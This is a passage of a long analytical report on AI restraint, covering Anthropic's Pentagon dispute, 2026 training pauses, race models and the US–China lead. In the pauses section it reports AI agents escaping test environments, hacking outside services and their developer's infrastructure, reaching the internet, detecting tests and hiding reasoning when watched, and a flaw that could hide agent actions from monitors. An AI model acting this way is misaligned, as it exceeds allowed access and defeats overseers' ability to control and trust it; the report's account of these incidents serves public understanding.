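The revolt did keep Google out of weapons work for almost seven years, until the company dropped its pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google's managers had come to accept the argument that restraint at home helps rivals. In 2026 the company agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

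### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on those networks, through a partnership with Palantir that began in November 2024. Its model Claude gave the Maven software its language abilities. Early in 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

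President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from the department's contracts (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). The dispute tests whether a careful supplier can hold to a limit that its buyer rejects, but it is not an example of backlash, because no protest had forced Anthropic to act.

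SpaceX, OpenAI and Google agreed to supply the classified networks. OpenAI accepted the wording "all lawful purposes", but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If those limits are as firm as Anthropic's, the change of supplier made little difference to the risk. But critics of the deal argued that the limits only restate existing law, in which case the Pentagon got what Anthropic had refused to give it.

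Replacing Claude took time. American forces used it through Maven in the Iran war, according to news reports cited by CSIS, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply "turn on a few other models". Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon difficulty for a while, unlike Google's. Michael also promised that the department would never again depend on a single model, so the next company to refuse will have less power.

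Courts have split over the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel order under a different law. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. They thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026)).

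While the ruling stands, the government can exclude a developer for setting its own safety limits, which gives other suppliers a reason not to set any.

Customers reacted in opposite ways. Anthropic told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), and the Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they were not using its products. But consumers rewarded the company, and CNBC reported at the end of February that Claude had reached the top of Apple's list of free apps. Anthropic had an incentive to predict large losses because it was seeking an injunction, and by September Karpf described it as winning the commercial race. Most of that success probably had other causes, though, such as the quality of its models.

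### Why pressure reaches some companies and misses others

Companies give way to pressure when resisting would hurt them more. Google risked losing sought-after engineers over a contract worth about $9 million. Amazon and Facebook had famous brands and faced questions from shareholders or courts. Microsoft lost nothing by refusing to sell to police departments, because they were not buying from it.

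Being well known does not by itself make a company yield to public pressure. Microsoft and Amazon have both contributed to Maven, even though they have the same staff and customers who objected to police facial recognition. Palantir is also well known, but it attracts employees who know that it works for armies, and its chief executive defends that work in public. Clearview's customers want the product that its critics condemn.

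These are a few well-known cases, and companies that quietly ignored a campaign rarely make the news, so the record probably makes pressure look more effective than it is. The pattern still matters for frontier AI because some developers are more exposed to pressure than others. The leading American laboratories have consumer products and staff whom rivals would gladly hire, which may be one reason some of them paused training in 2026. A developer that sells mainly to a government, or one that gives its models away and is based in a country where protest is dangerous, has much less to lose from a public backlash.

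Withdrawal can have a purpose even if it does not reduce the use of a technology. A Google engineer who thought it wrong to help choose targets had reason to stop, even if someone else took over the work. But anyone who wants the technology used less has to consider whether buyers can go elsewhere, and in both fields they found other sellers.

### Laws that bind every seller

Courts and regulators have restrained Clearview where protesters could not, which is the strongest evidence that backlash does not work only by threatening a company's reputation. The Illinois law that cost Facebook $650 million lets people sue any company that collects scans of their faces without consent. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under that law, and the 2022 settlement closed Clearview's database to most private businesses and, for five years, to state and local police in Illinois. Clearview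 had already left Canada in 2020, while privacy regulators there were investigating it.

To settle a separate lawsuit, Clearview offered the people in its database a 23 per cent stake in the company, which would have given them a financial interest in its growth. A court rejected the settlement in July 2026 and reopened the case.

Fines have worked less well. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024, saying the company had not changed its behaviour. Clearview has no EU office from which regulators could collect. Britain fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data about British residents, and the company is fighting both in court. Burt reports that Clearview says the deletion order could end its business, probably because it can't easily tell which faces belong to British residents. If that is true,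 the order threatens the company far more than the fine.

City bans on facial recognition apply to the buyer, so they hold whichever company is selling. San Francisco passed the first in 2019, and others had followed by the time Amazon extended its moratorium (Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*). Police can get round the bans by asking a neighbouring force to run the search. The *Washington Post* found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had done this at least five times and officers in Austin at least 13 times. Some cases may have gone unrecorded, but these numbers are tiny for two large cities over several years, so the bans seem to have prevented far more searches than they shifted to other forces.

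Bans can also be short-lived. Virginia and New Orleans both loosened theirs in 2022. In Britain, South Wales Police paused its use of facial recognition after losing a court case in 2020 and later resumed.

A general rule, unlike a voluntary withdrawal, also binds careless companies, but it fails where it exempts the largest buyers. Biometric Update notes that the Illinois settlement did not cover federal agencies. ICE's spending on Clearview grew after the settlement.

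In military AI, the government would have to restrict itself. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, the limits that Anthropic tried to set alone would apply to every supplier, and the Pentagon could not escape them by changing contractors. Foreign armies would remain free to build fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would cite that as its reason to oppose the law. That argument does not apply to the surveillance of Americans, because banning it would give rivals no advantage.

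## The AI companies' own pauses in 2026

Google lost little by giving up Project Maven, and IBM lost little by giving up facial recognition, because neither business was central to them. But in 2026 several leading AI developers slowed their work on building better models, which their value depends on. Their pauses are the closest we have to a direct test of whether a careful company falls behind when it stops.

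### Who slowed down and who did not

OpenAI paused first, after a group of its AI agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face and, Fortune (2026) reported, four other services that OpenAI did not name. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down a service that its training runs used, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

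OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller runs and tests continued, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In its policy newsletter, the company stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

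OpenAI had another reason to slow down on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required it to slow work on such a model until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. It also judged its new safeguards good enough, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model that week.

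OpenAI paused some work again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of agents to attack its defences. Some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. On 28 September it halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*.

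On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It had also been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 of them by Fortune's count.

On 30 November Amodei announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic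 is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained model help develop later ones.

Meta delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while implying that the industry did not need a joint slowdown, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Delaying a launch does not by itself slow training.

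Google is not publicly known to have paused anything. It disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, and its leaders endorsed Amodei's call to slow down within a day of his making it, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. But it then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by the count of Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan site hostile to Amodei's proposals.

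### Why they slowed down

No law required any of these pauses. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

OpenAI's explanations cite the attack, Astra's abilities and the company's safety policy, and do not mention protests or elections. Anthropic's delay also came before the Democratic victories of 3 November. Freedom Bunker notes that Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus, published in late October, that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month to protect the model from theft.

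In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Public opinion may have made pauses easier to defend, since two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a career advice organisation. Even so, the pauses are better evidence of how companies respond to accidents than to backlash. They can still help test the critics' claim, because a company that stops gives its rivals the same opportunity whatever its reason.

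### How much the pauses amounted to

Freedom Bunker quotes a critic who accused Anthropic of missing its schedule by six weeks and then presenting the delay as moral restraint. The prospectus is some evidence against that accusation, because a company can be sued for making false statements in a prospectus. But the delay could have had several causes, and only Anthropic's managers know what would have happened without the safety concerns.

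Anthropic also gave up less because of when it paused releases. On 9 November, three weeks before announcing the pause, it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, its most powerful models so far. "We called for pacing, not pausing," the company's head of product management for research told CNBC.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, has more basic doubts about Amodei's strategy. Amodei calls it a "race to the top" because he expects competitors to copy Anthropic's good practices to win staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pulls competitors into that race too. He considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them doesn't justify drawing competitors into the race.

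Mowshowitz also questions whether the promised checks can stop anything. He expects that Meta or xAI could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously, and says that Anthropic itself wrote one safety document to comply with California's law and keeps another as its real policy. The large companies already test their models, but nothing forces them to act on the results. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but he finds they have given less, partly to protect trade secrets.

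The release of Astra supports his worry about tests. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

Some of the security work was real, though. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

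### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. In November it said that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it had acted without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI used this claim of competitive harm to argue for common industry standards. OpenAI therefore had a reason to emphasise the harm.

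OpenAI's pauses of 14 and 11 days stopped reinforcement learning on its main models for about a third of the 73 days from 20 July to 1 October. Amodei called Anthropic's six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and usually six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but only 12 to 23 per cent of a six- to 12-month lead. These shares are upper limits, because Anthropic's research continues during the delay and some of the work it has brought forward would have been necessary anyway.

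There is little outside evidence that the pauses harmed the companies. OpenAI kept selling and releasing products while its training was paused, and it unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, two days into the 11-day pause and minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, ranks first on an index of coding agents from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This could be an early sign that the companies that paused are losing ground, but public rankings cover only released models. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, both companies have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell.

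Anthropic's delay did not deter investors, at least at first. They bought $81 billion of its shares on 19 November, after the prospectus had disclosed the postponement. The company's value reached $2 trillion that day and has since fallen to about $1.3 trillion, but AI shares in general were falling too. AI stocks also dropped in September after the chief executives called for a slowdown, so investors seem to expect slower progress to cost the whole industry money.

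There is no sign that staff left because a company paused. Jacob Coxon, whose departure was the autumn's best known, left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so a longer pause might have made him more willing to stay. Amodei says many recruits choose Anthropic for its responsible practices, though he has an obvious interest in believing this. He says he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down.

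It is too early to tell whether rivals sped up. Google must have begun training its autumn models well before they appeared, so the releases can't be a response to OpenAI's September pause. Models released in 2027 will be a better test.

80,000 Hours argues that companies will lose more by pausing as AI systems take over AI research. If a rival's AI can do several months of today's research in a month, a company that pauses for a month falls behind by that much research. It would presumably have similar AI researchers when it restarted, so it might still be only a month behind on the calendar. But a month's lead would then mean a much larger gap in ability, which matters a great deal if the first company to reach some threshold gains a lasting advantage.

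### Clauses that let a company loosen its safeguards

OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework in 2025 to allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said at the time that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. The reasoning is that one company's safeguard protects people less once another company sells the same capability without it.

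Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once promised to stop development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic limited that promise to cases where it has a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If it has such a lead, it still promises to delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead runs out. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

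Here Anthropic applies the critics' argument about backlash to itself. The argument is sound when the rival would be much more dangerous and would gain most of what the company lost by pausing. But if every developer adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. The promise would apply only to a company that was well ahead, when pausing is easiest.

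The company that wants to continue also judges whether its lead is significant. Anthropic has eased its commitments before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures before reaching the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released a level-three model in May 2025, it had defined the abilities that would trigger level four but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. Anthropic said later revisions had replaced the 2023 text.

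The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the race they now cite as a reason. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Neither company is publicly known to have used its clause during the 2026 pauses. In September Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. His statement is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a competitor does, unless he thinks the policy's conditions rule out recklessness.

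### Why a close race makes developers less careful

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the logic behind such clauses in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a winner at 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing one.

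A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anybody causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, for a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If the follower lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so a leader who wants to win can't choose a safety level above *d*/*e*. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

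| Gap between the teams | Mild hostility (*e* = 0.25) | Moderate hostility (*e* = 0.5) | Total hostility (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous, because the best two are then usually closer together.

Information about capabilities can also increase the danger. If two totally hostile teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1 and neither knows even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the average gap is one-third and the average risk is 67 per cent. The risk is higher because teams that know a race is close cut safety the most, since a small cut could decide the winner.

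OpenAI plans to publish regular measurements of its models' progress. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, such openness would make a close race more dangerous. But OpenAI also wants companies to agree on the safeguards each must have before going further, and the teams in the model cannot make agreements or check each other's precautions.

The model only partly supports the critics. With a gap of 0.2 and moderate hostility, the leader chooses safety level 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader insisted on 0.9 instead, the follower would overtake it and win with a level just under 0.7. The risk would still fall to about 30 per cent, because the follower would cut safety only as far as it had to. The leader's caution would increase the risk only if the follower went below 0.4. However, the leader would be slightly worse off choosing 0.9, so it needs a rule or an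 agreement to make it do so.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race of this kind, analysing the choices of 338 volunteers recruited online. Each volunteer played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so players could not plan around a known final round.

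The player who had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that people who generally like risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60 per cent.

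The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was that participants copied each other. When the two players were level, a participant who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just played Unsafe. The effect of position was less clear than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. If position made no difference, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 5 per cent of the time. In an analysis that ignored participants' first-round choices, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

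The payoffs alone could explain much of the copying. Over an average game of nine rounds, a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe would earn 5.4 points. If the player always chose Unsafe too, they would tie and earn 68 points, or 27 on average after allowing for a 60 per cent chance of losing them. A participant could work this out and choose Unsafe without any fear of falling behind.

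Fernández Domingos and Han list several limits. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone. The competition was the same in every group, so the experiment can't show that more of it makes people less safe. Nor can online volunteers playing for small sums stand in for a company's directors, who answer to investors, staff and courts. (Han's funding came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.)

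Within those limits, the experiment shows that risk-taking can spread between players even when the risk is high. It also offers some hope for companies that pause, because participants were more likely to switch to Safe when their rivals had just played it. OpenAI similarly matched Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, although Google's run of releases suggests that companies do not always copy restraint.

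### Which rules put careful developers at a disadvantage

IFP proposes five tests for any policy on automated AI research. One is that it should "avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs and countries". The others are that it should target only serious and irreversible harms, spread existing AI quickly, be worth having even if the risks prove small, and not create a regulator that is likely to misuse its power.

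A voluntary pause favors less careful developers, because only the companies careful enough to stop lose ground. The loss is small when the pause is short and the company's lead is long, as with OpenAI's 11-day pause. It is also smaller if competitors pause too, or if customers and recruits reward the company for pausing, but the company has to stop before it knows whether either will happen.

IFP's own version of pacing would reduce the cost. Once AI research passed a danger threshold, companies would move computing power and staff from the riskiest work to safety research or serving customers. A company that served more customers during a pause would keep its revenue but still fall behind in frontier development.

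Amodei supports a form of liability in which a company pays for the harm it causes if it failed to take reasonable care. This should favour careful companies, because those that save money on safeguards risk an enormous bill. The advantage shrinks as the possible harm grows, because a company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even if it causes $500 billion of damage. Courts also act only after the harm, and a victim may be unable to collect from a foreign developer. Mowshowitz thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own, and Amodei agrees that it needs regulation alongside it.

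A rule for all large developers comes closest to passing the test. If every company above a certain size has to run the same checks or wait the same time before using a new model, no domestic company gains an advantage by skipping these steps. A tech founder quoted by Freedom Bunker objects that such rules let the largest companies shut out smaller ones that can't afford lawyers. This is a reason to exempt small developers, but a threshold set too high would let a careless company work just below it.

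Mowshowitz's doubts about risk reports also apply to a common rule. If a company can meet the rule on paper, those that follow its spirit are still at a disadvantage to those that don't. The rule therefore protects careful companies only if inspectors have access inside the others and can block a model that fails. Even then, an American rule would not bind developers in China.

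## What would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed

Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the research organisation GovAI, quotes his warning that if they slow by more than that, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead". (The CCP is the Chinese Communist Party.)

He assumes that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. That is right if Chinese developers would keep the same speed whatever American developers did. But if part of their progress comes from following the United States, an American slowdown would slow them too, and each month of delay would shorten the lead by less than a month. How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead therefore depends on the length of the lead, which researchers have measured roughly, and on how much Chinese speed depends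 on American speed, which they have hardly measured.

### How far behind Chinese models are

ChinaTalk considers Epoch AI's work on the gap between American and Chinese models the most thorough. Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into one index of capability. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

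Those months measure how long ago an American model first scored as well as the best Chinese model does now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time the trailing side will need to reach today's best score. Amodei's limit concerns the forward-looking gap, which forecasters can only guess at because it depends on future rates of progress.

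Government testers disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. The UK's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model performed about as well as closed models (those offered only as a service) released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the same DeepSeek model eight months behind and concluded that the gap was widening. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, the American agency probably has a political agenda, and an independent index from Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady.

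When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, it said the model was comparable to the best American ones. A joint US–UK government assessment put Kimi K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

The latest figures come from late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Epoch put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article projects that the gap will reach as much as nine months, because Chinese labs have lost some of their access to rented chips and to the reasoning of American models. Nobody has yet measured a nine-month gap.

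The gap between open and closed models can look long or short depending on how it is measured. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. But the difference in ability was eight points on Epoch's index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out, so ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. Test scores may also overstate how good Chinese models are. The American agency found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. The true lead is therefore more likely to be nine months than five, though the two extra months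 are one analyst's estimate.

### What Chinese labs gain by following

Fast-following means advancing by using a leader's discoveries. Its best-documented form is distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the Senate Judiciary Committee as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it was accusing five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

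Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, so it has a reason to exaggerate the problem. Several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on the practice. But OpenAI and Google have also reported such campaigns, and Hindustan Times adds that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

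Chinese labs can follow American labs in ways other than distillation. They can use the cheaper training data and proven methods in ChinaTalk's cycling comparison, and they can pick up ideas from people in the same circles or steal them. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

ChinaTalk bases its estimate of the effect on figures from the Institute for Progress (IFP). The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how ability has risen with compute in the past, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares the effect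 to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That matches IFP's estimate, because if four doublings of compute (a factor of 16) equal a 13-month lead, two doublings (a factor of four) equal 6.5 months.

Each figure rests on an uncertain assumption. Using the ratio of 16 assumes that total compute is what matters, but labs divide their chips between training, experiments and customers in proportions they don't publish. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project starts from a ratio of five and expects a lead of only three to six months, partly because each country's chips are spread across many companies and uses other than AI.

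Converting a compute advantage into months of lead is harder still. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so a doubling would give about four to seven months. The AI Futures figures imply only one to three months, though they may already allow for some copying. The historical relationship may also no longer hold now that labs spend much of their compute on reinforcement learning.

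The 6.5-month figure for distillation has the weakest evidence. IFP calibrated it partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines the same experiments. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute on a set of difficult science questions, and at least a hundred times less on a mathematics test. Because the reduction varies so much between tests, it is a poor guide to overall ability. Epoch's tentative guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which is compatible with IFP's factor of four but not enough to offset a tenfold shortage of chips.

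Beren (2026), whose company Zyphra also distils, doubts in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distillation matters so much. Beren argues that copied outputs mostly help early in training, while the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Chinese labs distil, on this account, because it is cheaper than paying experts to write training data, and China has plenty of such experts. If Beren is right, distillation saves Chinese labs mainly money rather than time, and a lab that lost access to American models would recover quickly.

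ChinaTalk suspects that total help is worth more than 6.5 months because distillation is only one channel. But by its own figures, subtracting 6.5 from 13 already gives the measured gap, which leaves nothing for cheap data, published methods or theft. And if the true lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk thinks, following recovers only about four of the 13 months, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

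Chinese labs might instead be closing the gap by using their chips better. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese labs focus much more of their research on efficiency than American labs do, largely out of necessity, and DeepSeek has produced methods that others adopted. ChinaTalk and Epoch both doubt that this explains much. Labs with more compute can run more experiments, probably have the best researchers, and can copy efficient methods as easily as anyone else. Saif Khan, an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that without distillation a gap of three to six months could almost double, which is similar to IFP's total. Still, a writer in the defence publication War on the Rocks notes that working out exactly how much of China's progress comes from distillation would be complex.

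### How long the lead would last

A simple model connects the two quantities. Suppose that both countries normally make one month of progress per month, so the lead stays constant. The United States then slows to a fraction *r* of its normal speed. A share *d* of Chinese progress depends on following and slows by the same proportion, while the rest continues as before. China now makes (1 − *d*) + *dr* months of progress each month and the United States makes *r*. The difference, which is how fast the lead shrinks, comes to (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*). A lead of *L* months therefore lasts

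*L* / ((1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)) months.

With a seven-month lead, the United States could slow to half speed and stay ahead for 14 months if none of China's progress depends on following the United States, and for 28 months if half of it does.

| American speed | Lead lasts if *d* = 0 | If *d* = 0.25 | If *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete pause | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 14 months | 19 months | 28 months |
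| Three-quarters speed | 28 months | 37 months | 56 months |

A slowdown would also delay American AI, which is what safety researchers want. The United States can delay by a total of *L* / (1 − *d*) before it loses its lead, where *L* is the lead and *d* is the share of the American delay that also delays China. This total is the same whether the United States slows a little for a long time or stops for a short one. Amodei's limit is the case where *d* is zero. He hopes for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels. With a seven-month lead, the United States could delay for a year without falling behind only if *d* is at least 0.42, and for two years only if it is at least 0.71. With a nine-month lead, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.63.

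Nobody has measured *d*. IFP's figures suggest it is about a half, since a Chinese lab relying only on its own progress would need about 13 months instead of 6.5 to overtake the United States if American progress stopped. But that number has all the weaknesses of the estimate it is based on.

The model also assumes that Chinese labs would slow as soon as American labs did. But according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese equivalents of a new American model tend to arrive four to six months later, so if the United States slowed tomorrow, Chinese labs would still have months of American work to absorb. Suppose they kept up full speed for six months before slowing, and *d* = 0.5. The American lead would then last 22 months instead of 28 if the United States ran at half speed, and eight months instead of 14 if it paused completely.

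Catching up is easier than pulling ahead, though. Copying can bring a lab level with the model it copies but not past it, and Epoch expects that the copy will usually be somewhat worse. In a complete pause, Chinese labs might therefore catch up in seven or eight months and then need several more to overtake American labs. During those months the two countries would be nearly equal, which is when the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman predicts the worst cuts in safety.

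American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects them to find ways around it. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers that offer access to Claude and sometimes sell customers' conversations as training data. Coding ability is especially hard to protect, because a model that edits a developer's files has to reveal what it does.

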